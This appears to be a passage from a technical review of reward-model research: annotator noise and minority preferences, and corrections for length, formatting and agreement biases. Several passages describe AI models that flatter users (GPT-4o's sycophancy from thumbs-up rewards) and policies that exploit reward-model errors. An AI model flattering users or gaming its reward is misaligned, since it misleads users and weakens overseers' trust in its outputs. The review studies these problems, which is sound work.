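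In a stricter count, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) had score gaps of at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers. Even some of those 65 gaps don't matter for a reward model, which learns from how a person ranked the answers they compared. A person might score the same greeting 50 beside good alternatives and 100 beside bad ones without any change in taste.

The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. In it, 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls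 and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels.

However, this was partly a shared reaction to the wording. The average rating was 80 for the first version of the reactor request and 65 for the second. Because the wording moves many people's ratings in the same direction, a complexity penalty or a bottleneck would probably keep this artefact.

### What a consistency filter changes

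Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers kept only the more consistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each annotator $a$ an inconsistency ratio for each theme $t$ in which that person had rated at least five requests:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}_a^{\mathrm{rand}}(t)]}.$$

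Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had ratios below 1.

The annotators with below-median ratios rated requests as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the annotators with above-median ratios did. Across individuals, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. To measure the effect on majority judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a request above 50.

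The paper's summary says that filtering out inconsistent annotators moves mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority judgement on 18.6% of requests. Its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Keeping only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 judgements (11%), while keeping only the inconsistent half flipped 11 judgements. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

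An effect of 11% is still large, but it doesn't show that the filter removed noise. The ratio compares ratings of different requests, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from benign to plainly harmful. If each theme contains the same mix of mild and severe requests as the whole dataset, an annotator who consistently rates every request purely by its severity will have a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm near 90 and everything about finance near 20 will look much more consistent.

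The same results therefore also show how much a filter can change whose views count. It would remove the more permissive half of the annotators, and a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would presumably favour refusing more borderline requests. Some of the people removed may have been careless, but others may have judged each request on its details. Ghafouri and colleagues see the link with permissiveness as evidence of a directional bias in noisy ratings, but it could equally reflect a difference of opinion about what is harmful.

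The effect is harder to interpret because dropping any 50 annotators would probably flip some judgements, and because the dataset over-samples borderline requests. A comparison with random halves of the annotators would help. However, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't single out any of the groups that the researchers measured. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

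### Predicting what real people choose next

Li and colleagues had already run a version of the replication test on the same 100 people. They gave language models 100 of the rated requests as examples and asked them to predict each person's ratings of the other 50. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 25.4 points when the examples included the average ratings, and 19.6 points when they included the person's own ratings. Personal examples also improved the predictions of every other model tested this way.

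Some of the disagreement in PluriHarms is therefore stable, which the noise defence doesn't predict. However, the gain may partly reflect how people use a scale. Someone who rates everything 20 points higher than average will do so on new requests too, but the habit would cancel out if they were choosing between two answers. It would also be useful to know whether personal examples help as much for the annotators whom a consistency filter would remove.

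The PRISM ratings are closer to the choices that train reward models. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants and found that people differed stably in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. Carelessness wouldn't explain why participants who asked for shorter answers in their feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

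Yet these differences barely helped to predict held-out choices. Personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone's pooled preferences raised it by 1.11. Movva and colleagues' personalised weights for prose also helped only slightly.

Chen and colleagues point out that the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well. Accuracy can also miss differences between people. If one person prefers longer answers 55% of the time and another 65% of the time, the best guess for both is the longer answer, so knowing their individual preferences doesn't improve accuracy. Answer lengths also varied little because the models had instructions to stay under 50 words.

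More choices per person would allow a better test, but few datasets have enough. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses data from people with at least five preference pairs on questions where tastes might differ. Only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users remained after filtering. The benchmark also includes 723 users from PRISM.

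For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on that person's own earlier ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings, one was generic, and one had only a written description of the user. The two models trained on ratings did better than the other two, but the personalised model did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings.

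This is the best evidence that developers lose little by pooling, because real people judged models trained on their own choices. But pooling may have lost little partly because it preserved some minority preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that a model trained on pooled ratings can pick up some preferences from the questions people ask, as the reward model trained on HH-RLHF did. A complexity penalty could remove that adaptation. Some tastes may also have changed over the two years.

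*PEBS* (2026) reports that a pooled reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted 64% of PRISM choices by participants who were not in its training data. A similar model with 0.5 billion parameters was about three points worse, so some of the smaller model's errors were predictable rather than noise. A single model's error rate therefore doesn't measure how much noise the choices contain.

### Larger gains for simulated users

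Studies with simulated users report much larger gains from modelling people separately. To test their reward features, Barreto and colleagues constructed users who either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model was not given these properties and learned its own features from the choices of training users. It then predicted the choices of 500 new users after seeing a few examples from each.

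With 32 learned features and ten examples per user, Barreto and colleagues' model was right about 70% of the time. A linear baseline, which took a reward model trained on pooled choices and refitted only its last layer for each user, did no better than the pooled model without adaptation. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that pooled training hadn't learned the features needed to tell users apart. If a bottleneck removed such features from the internal representation, personalising the last layer presumably wouldn't bring them back either.

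In another test, which they describe as modelling groups of real users, existing reward models stood in for people. One dataset had eight stand-ins and another had ten, and the method had to predict the choices of one after training on the rest. It matched or beat the baselines in most cases. Each stand-in was trained on human choices, so it reflects an average of many people's tastes. The researchers also kept only examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, which makes personalisation more useful than it would be on ordinary data.

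*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied minorities specifically, using two datasets of simulated users. The first had 100 users, each defined by a set of weights on ten reward models. The weights were so uneven that almost every user copied one of the ten. The minority was the 15 users whose choices had the least support among the others. The second dataset had 500 users, who each preferred one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of the other three styles, one of which was literary.

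PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then a single model that reproduces the specialists' judgements. Training uses group labels, but the final model needs only the user's identity and some of their past choices. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods for personalising a reward model, and the minority specialists are P-RLHF models trained further on minority data.

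| Reward model | Reward-model users: minority | Reward-model users: majority | Style users: minority | Style users: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialists | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On the style data, the shared reward had an overall accuracy of 71.7% but was right for the minorities less than a third of the time, so reversing its predictions would have served them better. Personalisation didn't always help either, as GPO did much worse than the shared reward for the minority in the first dataset.

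None of the models used a generic prior, so these losses come from pooling. They show that what a shared reward fails to capture need not be noise, but they can't show how much of it is noise in practice, because the simulated users followed fixed rules and their tastes were bound to replicate. Real people are less regular and more varied. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones, and they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own consistency would allow.

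The noise defence is therefore only partly right. Real annotators contradict themselves often enough that many weak patterns in preference data are probably noise. But some minority tastes do replicate, including a taste for brevity, and a rule that uses only pooled labels can't distinguish them from noise. The gains measured on real people's choices are so small that the average user may lose little when a prior removes such tastes, but the people who hold them may lose more.

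### When ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o

A small group can feel strongly about a quality that others consider a flaw. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model known for its warm tone, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It also said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. The share was higher among people who could choose it, since free users couldn't. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% is a lot of people, and many of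 them had presumably chosen GPT-4o repeatedly.

Users preferred GPT-4o partly because it flattered them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it was too agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on a targeted test, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can make users less satisfied. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that training on people's ratings made their models more sycophantic.

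After the protests, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier but tried to avoid flattery, and said it found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. It later let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, which serves a minority without imposing its taste on everyone else.

Withdrawing GPT-4o was a product decision that replaced the whole model, so nobody can attribute the lost warmth to a generic prior or any other particular training rule. OpenAI heard about the loss immediately because users could name the model they missed. If a complexity penalty or a bottleneck had removed the same warmth before release, users would have had nothing to compare the new model with.

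## Experiments that correct reward models for length and style

Researchers who deliberately correct a reward model can score the same answers before and after the correction. Most of these experiments target length, and the correction can have three effects. The model may stop rewarding padding, which is the aim. It may stop rewarding detail that readers want, or it may start to score short answers above better long ones, which reverses the original bias. Any of these effects can weaken the link between reward and length, so a good test needs pairs of answers in which someone knows what the extra words contribute.

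All the corrections in this section are named corrections, so they are only indirect evidence about generic priors.

### Correct answers that lose because they are long

*One Bias After Another* provides the best evidence of reversed bias, using school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The researchers had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long, and the researchers count any gap between the two rates as length bias.

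They tested an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four newer ones that score near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows how often each chose the correct solution. The last two columns give the results after a correction that removes a direction from the model's activations.

| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long | Short, after removal | Long, after removal |
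|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was longer. The newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct solution was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was short and 44% of the time when it was long.

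The researchers attribute this reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the researchers had no version of the same models trained on uncurated data for comparison. The models may also have scored the long solutions lower for other reasons, such as rambling or mistakes in the added steps.

Few people want to read 477 words about a school mathematics problem, so it is reasonable for a reward model to penalize long solutions. The penalty becomes a mistake when it outweighs correctness, and this test is well designed to detect that.

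The test is much less informative about whether a model has stopped rewarding padding or stopped rewarding detail that people value. In the rewriting prompt, the researchers asked for more explanation, thorough treatment of each step and additional context, which a stuck pupil might want. A reward model that gave credit for the explanation would choose the long correct solution more often than the short one, and this would count as bias in the test. By aiming for length to have no effect once correctness is fixed, the researchers therefore treat added explanation as if it were padding.

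### Removing a direction from the activations

The correction in *One Bias After Another* works on a model that has already finished training. A reward model converts each answer into a list of numbers, its activations $h$, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for long correct solutions and for short correct solutions, took the difference, and scaled it to a length of 1:

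$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{long}} - \bar h_{\text{short}} \rVert}.$$

For any new answer, they then subtract the part of its activations that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing is left in that direction. If the last step from activations to score is linear, so that $r = w^\top h$, the corrected score is

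$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

The factor $w^\top p$ is positive if the model rewards the direction and negative if the model penalises it. The same procedure can therefore lower the scores of long answers in the DeBERTa model and raise them in the newer ones.

In the newer models, removal shrank the accuracy gap between short and long solutions from 7–25 percentage points to 3–7, and hardly changed accuracy on the short ones. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on long solutions fell by 37 points because its earlier success on them had come from length alone.

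So for the newer models, the correction restored credit for long answers, presumably for padding as well as for explanation. The test can't detect credit for padding because it includes no long incorrect solutions. A model that received a flat bonus for length would improve on the test in the same way, and might then prefer a long wrong solution to a short correct one. In a further experiment, the reward models picked the best of 64 ordinary solutions to each problem, and the correction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, which is somewhat reassuring.

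Removal could still damage a model that was already right. Suppose that the rewriting adds one unit of explanation and one of padding, and that the model represents them along perpendicular directions and gives one point per unit of explanation and none for padding. After full removal, the model gives half a point per unit of explanation and deducts half a point per unit of padding. The earlier calculation for thoroughness and padding gave the same result when the two varied equally.

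A simple correlation with length can also be misleading. On RewardBench 2, the four newer models' scores correlated with length at between 0.27 and 0.47, although the same models penalised length in the mathematics test. Removal made the correlations slightly stronger, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. A developer who saw only these correlations might have corrected the models in the wrong direction, at least for mathematics. Longer answers on RewardBench 2 may be better on average, or the models may treat length differently outside mathematics.

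Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five points, the spread among the highest-ranked models. That margin is reasonable for overall quality, but a model could lose a rare trait entirely and stay well within it.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes a related correction that suppresses individual neurons whose activity correlates with a listed feature. The correction edits fewer than 2% of a model's neurons, and most of the relevant ones are in early layers. The paper reports less sensitivity to the listed features with no trade-off in performance. Such benchmark results are good evidence against widespread damage, but they don't show whether the correction lowers the reward for padding without also lowering it for useful detail.

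### Confidence and agreement

The loss of valued signal is easier to measure for features other than length. A statement of confidence is useful when high confidence goes with correct answers, and *One Bias After Another* tests whether reward models prefer higher confidence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which version each model scored highest. They calculated the correlation between this preferred confidence and correctness. The table shows this correlation at several strengths of removal. It omits the DeBERTa model, whose correlation stayed close to zero.

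| Reward model | No removal | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but it cut the correlation by more than half for the two Llama-based models, which had already used confidence fairly well. Half-strength removal harmed none of these models, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a partial correction does much less damage. However, the researchers could compare strengths only because they knew which answers were correct, and a developer correcting for length in advice about sleep has no set of known correct answers.

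Hedging shows a similar trade-off. Before correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and correction almost eliminated this penalty. But the researchers say that a capable reward model should prefer a correct answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Averaged over the five models and four question sets, models that had identified the correct answer preferred the direct version 92% of the time before correction and 65% afterwards. When they had failed to identify it, the rate fell from 81% to 40%. The models thus became better at matching their preference for directness to what they knew, but their preference for stating correct answers directly, which the researchers considered right, also weakened.

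The results for agreement with the user were worse. In this test, the user suggests an answer to a multiple-choice question. Agreement is helpful if the suggestion is correct and the reward model would have chosen wrongly without it. It is harmful if the suggestion is wrong and the model would otherwise have chosen correctly. On mathematics questions, removing the agreement direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B cut helpful agreement from 96% to 28% and raised harmful agreement from 76% to 89%. On the other three question sets, harmful agreement fell by 3 to 14 points, while helpful agreement fell by 43 to 58.

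This is the clearest case here of a correction that removes signal that people value. The researchers conclude that the model represents agreement along the same direction as information it needs, so a linear correction can't separate them. Thoroughness and padding may overlap in the same way, but no comparable test labels each extra detail as wanted or unwanted.

### Fitting the bias and removing it in training

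Other corrections change the reward model during training. The bias-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, alternates every eight steps between training the reward model and training the small network that predicts the reward model's scores from length.

The network's predictions don't have to follow a straight line. In one example, the reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would keep lowering the scores of longer answers even where extra length no longer raised the reward, so it could reverse the bias for those answers.

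The accuracies given earlier, split by whether the annotator preferred the longer or the shorter answer, allow a rough check for reversal. Annotators chose the longer answer in about 58% of the test pairs. The uncorrected model built on Qwen2.5-7B chose it in about 65% and the corrected one in about 57%. For Gemma2-9B, the share fell from about 69% to 54%. Both corrected models ended up close to the annotators' rate, which suggests that the correction did not cause a large reversal. But a model could match this rate and still choose the longer answer in the wrong pairs.

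Zhao and colleagues also used the reward models to relabel preference pairs, then trained policies on those labels. With bias fitting, the Qwen policy's answers were 30% shorter than with the uncorrected reward model, and their win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and tends to favour longer answers, so the shorter answers probably won despite that bias. This is good evidence that most of what disappeared was padding. But the win rate is an average over all prompts, so it doesn't show what happened on the prompts where people wanted detail. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt whether preferences should be independent of length, and that doubt applies most strongly to those prompts.

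### Corrections that depend on the prompt or the content

A correction could account for prompts that call for longer answers. Zhao and colleagues mention one such method, ALBM by Bu and colleagues, in which a prompt analyser adjusts the reward according to the prompt. Response-conditioned modelling, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to separate a user's length requirements from the judgement of content. If someone asks for a detailed explanation, length is then partly about following the request. This distinction could protect detail that a user asks for, but many people want detail without saying so.

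Kim and colleagues argue that response-conditioned modelling relies on loosely controlled pairs of answers, so content may change along with length. Their own method, described earlier, includes about 214,000 training pairs that match an original answer with a worse version of similar length. These pairs train the reward model to keep rewarding detail, which a length penalty doesn't do.

The reward-model results don't show whether this safeguard worked. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on those pairs. On the Chat category of RewardBench, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, roughly the rate for guessing. In the overall average, this fall was offset by a rise in accuracy on safety questions from 33.4% to 52.9%. The original model may have relied on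 length in the Chat category, or the correction may have damaged its ability to judge conversation. The resulting policy's better win rate is indirect evidence for the first explanation.

### Hiding which answer is longer

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, penalises information about a listed attribute. For length, the attribute is which of the two answers is longer. A small classifier predicts this from the difference between the answers' activations, and the reward model learns to predict preferences while making the classifier's predictions less reliable. Unlike a correlation penalty, DIR can also suppress nonlinear relationships.

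But thoroughness also predicts which answer is longer. In the earlier example, if thoroughness and padding vary equally, the classifier could identify the longer answer 75% of the time from a representation that contains only thoroughness. The penalty therefore pushes the reward model to discard its information about thoroughness too, even if it has never rewarded padding.

Li and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. It fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR, the lowest value of any method they tested. The reduction is modest, since a linear fit on length would explain 28% of the variance in reward with ordinary training and 22% with DIR.

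Even this figure is probably a poor guide to what a policy would learn, because it seems to pool answers to different prompts. Adding two points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers compare with each other, but it can considerably change the correlation across prompts. In *One Bias After Another*, the average size of the correlation within a prompt was only 0.10 before removal and 0.04 after, on open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval. These figures aren't directly comparable with DIR's because the models and prompts differ.

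The preferred answers in DIR's training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). Li and colleagues infer that ordinary training produces a preference for length even when the preferred answers aren't longer. They may be right, but the correlation between length and score could also arise because some prompts receive both longer answers and higher scores, or because the longer answers on RM-Bench are better.

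Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% over nine standard benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for the baseline, 63.9% with ALBM and 61.4% with a fixed length penalty. However, about three quarters of DIR's gain over the baseline came from TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. Without TriviaQA, the average gain would be 0.9 points instead of 3.4. With a different starting model, the gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks.

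Another language model also chose the DIR policy's answers over the baseline's 54.3% of the time, even though DIR's were 10% shorter. These results don't suggest that DIR removed much valued detail. But most of the nine benchmarks have checkable answers, so their scores would hardly drop if the policy's open-ended advice lost useful detail.

### Deleting answers with lists and bold text

The simplest correction is to delete the training examples that contain the feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tried this for lists and bold text. Deleting every training pair in which at least one answer used either format removed 57% of the data. The paper's bias test uses 200 pairs of answers that are identical except for the formatting, so a model that ignores formatting should choose each version half the time.

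They also tried penalizing the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. Li and colleagues later applied DIR in the same setup. The first four columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, and the last two show how often the formatted answer won.

| Correction | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Bold answer wins | List answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
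| None | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Deletion | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| Correlation penalty | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| DIR | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 51.2% | 52.0% |

All three corrections nearly eliminated the preference for formatting. Deletion also lowered accuracy in every category, by 4 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the drop in accuracy didn't come merely from losing a shortcut that had helped on those pairs.

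They attribute the damage to the smaller dataset, but they don't test this explanation by comparing the model with one trained after deleting 57% of the pairs at random. Lists are probably more common in answers to some kinds of question, such as requests for instructions. If so, their deletion would also remove much of the evidence about what people want from those answers.

The correlation penalty can also lower accuracy because it is badly estimated. Bold text appears in only about 3% of answers in the original dataset, compared with about a third for lists, so many training batches contain no bold text and the estimated correlation is unstable. The basic penalty for bold text lowered accuracy on the Chat category from 98.3% to 84.2%. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs with bold text and skipped the penalty elsewhere, accuracy was 98.0%. The bold answer won about equally often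 with both versions (56.0% and 54.5%), so the drop came from the poor estimate, not from losing something valuable about bold text. This suggests that correcting for a rare feature can do more damage than correcting for a common one.

Leaving a feature uncorrected has risks too. Zhang and colleagues found that an existing reward model preferred lists in 68.5% of their pairs, and that a version other researchers had retrained to remove several other biases preferred lists in 84%.

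The 50% target for formatting is debatable. It would be right if lists never helped readers, but the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled comparisons favoured lists about as often as reward models did. The uncorrected model in the table probably overrated lists, which won 92.5% of the time. But a model for which lists win half the time may be overcorrected, even though it would get a nearly perfect result on this test.

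## Experiments with compression and cross-source agreement

Few experiments test debiasing rules that don't target a specific feature. Most of these experiments report averages, which can hide the loss of a minority preference. The clearest early evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers could look at the individual examples that a simpler model got wrong.

### What simpler models get wrong first

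Pruning simplifies a trained network by deleting many of its weights. In 2019, Sara Hooker and co-authors trained 30 image classifiers at each of several levels of pruning and compared their most common prediction for each image with that of 30 unpruned networks. Average accuracy changed little, but the predictions differed on a small set of images, which were disproportionately atypical. Some of these images were mislabelled or showed several objects, so part of what pruning lost wasn't worth keeping.

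In their 2020 experiments, Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% samples of image datasets. They counted an image as memorised if networks labelled it correctly much more often when it was in their training sample. Removing these images reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, and they concern images with one correct label rather than matters of taste.

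Reward models also learn majority patterns first. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The preferred answer was the one with more upvotes after subtracting downvotes. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer was preferred, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one was. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data.

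Stopping training early, a common way to keep a model simple, would have preserved the majority pattern here and lost much of the rest. However, the pairs in which the shorter answer won don't represent a group of people who like brevity. A short answer may have won because it was correct and the long one wasn't.

The early models also relied on length too much, since their predictions correlated with it more strongly than the votes did. This excess shrank with more data and larger models, without any debiasing rule. At the same time, the models stopped getting better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgements, and sometimes got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that style affects those judgements more than it affects their models' predictions. If so, training on one community's votes taught the models to ignore a feature that another community likes.

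### An information bottleneck in a reward model

Miao and colleagues ran the most direct test of compression in a reward model. They applied their method, InfoRM, to reward models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In some experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, so they could check whether a policy was improving or only exploiting errors in the smaller model. InfoRM's bottleneck reduced this exploitation and also improved the policies' win rates in conversation and summarisation.

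These gains matter because a policy that exploits its reward model gets worse for everybody. But the simulation used a single stand-in with one set of preferences, so it contained no minority preference for the bottleneck to erase. The win rates average over many prompts and don't separate annotator groups or rare qualities, so they can't show whether a bottleneck erased a minority preference or preserved it. The earlier arithmetic suggests that it might preserve rare features that predict well.

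The 2025 paper on the same method, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adds a second use for the compressed representation. It reports that answers which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers there, so it penalises the policy for writing outliers. It measures how far an answer's representation $s$ lies from those of the starting model's answers, relative to their usual spread:

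$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's answers.

This penalty could discourage a rare quality even if the bottleneck has kept it. Suppose that one coordinate of $s$ is 1 if an answer warns about a drug interaction and 0 otherwise, that it is independent of the other coordinates, and that a share $p$ of the starting model's answers contain such a warning. The coordinate then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so an answer with the warning adds

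$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

to the squared distance. This is 1 if half of the answers contain the warning, 49 if 2% do, and 499 if 0.2% do. Real representations are less tidy, and the effect would be smaller if the developer compared answers only with others to similar prompts. Still, evidence that exploitative answers are outliers doesn't show that outliers are exploitative.

### Groups that the algorithm finds for itself

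Cross-source agreement requires sources, and many preference datasets don't record any. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, had the algorithm find its own groups. Their method changes how the policy is trained but leaves the reward model alone. A classifier sorts the policy's answers into two groups so as to make the groups' average returns as different as possible, where the return is the reward accumulated over an answer. The policy then learns to raise the overall average and shrink the difference. If the groups are equally large and have average returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, it maximises

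$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} - \beta\,\frac{(R_1-R_2)^2}{4}.$$

The groups turned out to be easy and hard cases. Returns rose quickly but erratically in the easy group, and slowly but steadily in the hard one. The method also relaxes the KL penalty for hard cases, which lets the policy move further from its starting point on them.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter policy. Human judges compared its answers with those of a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

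| Type of prompt | New method won | Tie | New method lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 38.7% | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| Requests for help | 28.5% | 60.7% | 10.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 37.1% | 42.7% | 20.2% |

The grouping seems to have helped. When the researchers removed it and kept only the relaxed KL penalty, the method's loss rate on requests for help, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 6.7% to 19.5%. The method also did well on unfamiliar data. Against a policy trained without a KL penalty, it lost 32.2% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 12.8% on news articles.

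A rule like this could protect rare requests if the policy finds them hard. But it can also narrow the gap by making the easy group worse. The derivative of the objective with respect to $R_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta(R_1-R_2)}{2},$$

which is negative once the first group leads by more than $1/\beta$. Beyond that point, lowering the first group's return improves the objective.

Some of the gap may also be meaningless, because a reward model can score all answers to one kind of prompt higher than all answers to another without affecting its loss. The policy would then be trained to equalise two scores whose difference doesn't measure quality.

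Equal returns also can't restore a preference that the reward model never learned. The results by prompt type are useful, but they aren't broken down by annotator, so we can't tell whether the method helped or hurt people with minority tastes.

### Making two domains look alike

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained the reward model itself to be invariant across domains. Their method, DIAL, is for a developer who has preference labels in one domain, the source, but only unlabelled text in another, the target. The reward model converts each prompt and answer into an embedding. A second network, the critic, learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings. The reward model learns to predict the source labels while making the two sets of embeddings hard for the critic to tell apart.

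The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound on the error in the target domain:

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T).$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors in the source and target domains, $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and $K$ limits how steeply the reward can change. Low source error and a small distance should therefore give low target error.

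However, the theorem assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, so its bound has no term for real differences in preference between them. If lawyers want case citations and other people don't, a model could predict one group's choices perfectly and make the two sets of embeddings identical, yet still be wrong about the other group.

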